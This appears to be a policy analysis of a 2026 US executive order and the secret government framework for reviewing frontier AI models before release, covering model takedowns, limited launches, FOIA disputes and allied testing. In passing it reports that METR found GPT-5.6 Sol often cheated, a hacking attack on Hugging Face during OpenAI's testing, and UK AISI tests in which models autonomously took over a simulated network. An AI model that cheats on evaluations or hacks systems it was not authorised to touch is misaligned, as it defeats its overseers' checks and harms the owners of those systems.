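Under the order, developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order allows for a stage between this release and public release when only the partners have the model, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing.

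### Two models go offline

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a mandatory power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using two models Anthropic had just released, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a nonprofit's later lawsuit over the framework. The government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

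Outside experts questioned whether Fable was dangerous enough to justify this. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) quoted Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon. Stamos found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. Officials may have had classified evidence that he had not seen, but outsiders cannot compare it with his findings while it remains secret.

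Others suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a national security risk in a dispute over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", though it noted that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* was also very critical, but acknowledged that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

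The next company was OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Two days later OpenAI released the model to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. It said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

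On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fable stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer of the two. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June. On 8 July Axios reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

The controls may have led to improvements. Fortune (2026) reported that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that its work had "yielded significant progress". But outsiders can't judge how much safer the models became without knowing what officials had found.

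### Did the limited release test anything?

The limited release of GPT-5.6 gave it a short real-world test. Altman said OpenAI had been planning an open launch, so the government's request added nearly two weeks in which only a few customers could use the model. These customers used it for their own work, and OpenAI could have fixed any faults they reported before the broad launch.

The preview was small, though. Suppose a fault appears only with software that one customer in 100 uses. If the 20 customers were a random sample, there was an 18% chance that at least one of them used that software. OpenAI had let nearly 200 partners try GPT-5.5 before its release, and a group that size would have raised the chance to about 87%. Each customer may have had thousands of employees using GPT-5.6, so the preview could still have revealed common faults.

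The customers were also the wrong people to test what worried officials. The government feared that hackers might misuse GPT-5.6, but it approved only customers it trusted not to. Their experience could show whether the model was useful and reliable, but not how well its safeguards would stand up to a determined criminal. To learn that, OpenAI needed red teamers who would try to break the safeguards, and it could have hired them without restricting anyone else's access.

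A limited release can protect people even if it doesn't test the model very well. Hospitals, banks and software companies can use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers get the same tool. The order lists this as a purpose of giving trusted partners early access.

It is hard to say what anyone learned from the preview of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress reports the government's approval in July but mentions no faults that customers discovered. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, but this is little evidence about the preview's value because METR was an outside evaluator with special access.

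The summer's most serious known incident was the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing and did not involve customers. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, cited an analysis in which Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The attack began a day after Axios reported the approval of GPT-5.6. Limiting a model to trusted customers does not restrict what it does inside the company.

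The new framework may have the same weakness. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing that late makes the results more relevant to the public, but a company's staff may already have been using the model for months.

### A rulebook for insiders

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff took part and that the White House did not plan to publish the document.

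Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that it covers only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. They also said it doesn't clearly define the "state-of-the-art" abilities or the national security risks that bring a model within its scope. Officials from several agencies would take part in the government's review, during which the model would stay in a high-security environment and detailed logs would record who used it.

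The government's reasons for secrecy have changed. In August a White House official implied that the framework was not classified, but told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell reported that the government also defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving.

On 1 September Protect Democracy sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked for similar information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate fixes for software flaws. It did not ask for the classified test or the threshold for covered models.

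A week later, 28 groups asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, the groups accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but they wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

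On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

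| Records withheld | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order from May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about approved partners | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential customer lists |

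The national security exemption applies only to information the government has properly classified. That is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August. The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed.

The government's list of withheld records includes messages about approved partners, dated from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began, to 17 September. OpenAI had described its preview customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which might mean only that officials had seen their names. The government describes the messages as identifying partners "cleared" for early access, which fits Altman's account better. The dates also suggest that officials kept approving customers well after the framework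 was complete.

The missing text also matters for outside testing. Protect Democracy reads the order as giving officials access before a developer may show the model to anyone else. The order's wording is narrower. It mentions only release to "other trusted partners" and does not specify whether an evaluator such as METR counts as one. Evaluators need not lose any time if they can work alongside officials, but if they must wait until officials finish, a company in a hurry may give them even less time than the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra.

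### Whether allies must wait

The public also does not know how the framework treats other governments. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any of them could be trusted partners. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing before release. The White House asked two companies to hold back new models until American officials had reviewed them. In October the British government announced that the institute had regained access.

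Security is one argument for letting a single government test a model first. Sharing a model with fewer organisations lowers the risk of a leak, and a developer may want to repair a dangerous weakness before showing the model to anyone else. But the AISI had already tested several American models in confidence. Once a model is public, British hospitals and banks also face the same attacks as American ones, so Britain's interest in early access is largely about security too.

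Putting American officials first also serves the aim of keeping the United States ahead of other countries. The June order refers to enhancing both "our national security and our global AI dominance", and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists remaining the global leader in AI as one of the country's aims. The order gives no security reason for making an ally wait.

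A second government's tests can reveal dangers that the first government missed. The gain is smaller if both look for the same things, as it is with extra human testers. Outsiders cannot tell how much the tests overlap while one government keeps its tests secret.

The AISI has shown that a government can test dangerous abilities and still publish useful results. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The network was hardened, and the institute had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two models' hacking abilities.

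The institute also disclosed what made its test easier than a real attack. It had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Readers can consider these conditions when judging the result. If the NSA's classified test had a similar setup error, the public would probably never know.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI had limited to about 20 customers in June, never managed to take over the same network. The public would need evidence like this to judge whether officials were being too cautious. The result doesn't prove the restriction was unnecessary, because a model can do a lot of harm without beating the institute's hardest test, and officials had to decide before this result was available.

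### Secret tests and secret rules

The government's best argument for secrecy is that it protects the test questions. Officials may know which systems hostile states are attacking and which methods they use, and public questions based on that knowledge would reveal it. Military testers with security clearances already test secret weapons this way. Secure enclaves might eventually let officials test a model without showing its developer the questions.

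*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praised the order for creating a government benchmark that could show when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. It called this a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order on AI. That may be right, but because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't check how well it measures danger.

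The case for hiding the rules is weaker. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told Mitchell, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." A hacker would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal. A thief could use the logs and storage rules to plan a theft, but officials could black out those passages.

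| What the government keeps secret | Best reason for secrecy | What outsiders can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Developers could train models to pass, and questions could reveal classified threats | Check whether the test is any good |
| Threshold for a covered model | A developer could aim just below it | Predict whether a model will need review |
| Rules of the review | Some security details could help a thief | Prepare for the review or point out gaps |
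| Names of trusted partners | The names come from companies' customer lists, and attackers might target them | Check for favouritism |

Secret rules can harm small developers even before their models need review. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. Their next models might be covered, though, and they can't design their security or plan a launch date around rules they have not seen. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions. Semafor reported that people in the industry worried such firms might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. The review would then miss some of the developers with the least experience of security testing.

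Companies that build products on other firms' models have a similar problem. Protect Democracy (2026) filed a declaration from one of them, Legion, whose representative said officials could suspend a model at a moment's notice "under criteria I cannot read". Such a company might pay for a second supplier it does not need, or rely on one model and lose it overnight, as Fable's users did in June.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election while refusing the other. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. But 20 unnamed customers had a more capable model than their competitors for nearly two weeks, and nobody outside the process could check why officials had approved them.

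Secret testing may hurt safety researchers most by hiding what the government's tests leave out. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports within about six weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. Protect Democracy argues that the researchers now working on fixes can't tell whether the government tests for the same kind of failure, or whether their fixes conflict with secret federal requirements. They may spend months repeating work the NSA has already done, or assume the agency has covered a danger it has never looked at.

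Congress could require more disclosure without making everything public. For example, it could require officials to report to it on their AI tests, as the Pentagon's test director must do for major weapons. The June order does not require such reports. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would replace the voluntary arrangement with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Developers could no longer opt out, so it would be more important for them to know the rules.

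The government has recently made room for more outside checks. On 3 December, the leaders of Trump's AI task force and of AI companies agreed on deadlines for parts of a nonbinding accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reported that the companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December. The companies also committed to set minimum standards for overseeing AI by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which cited the White House. The auditors will verify the safety of the companies' models, so they may never see the government's own tests.
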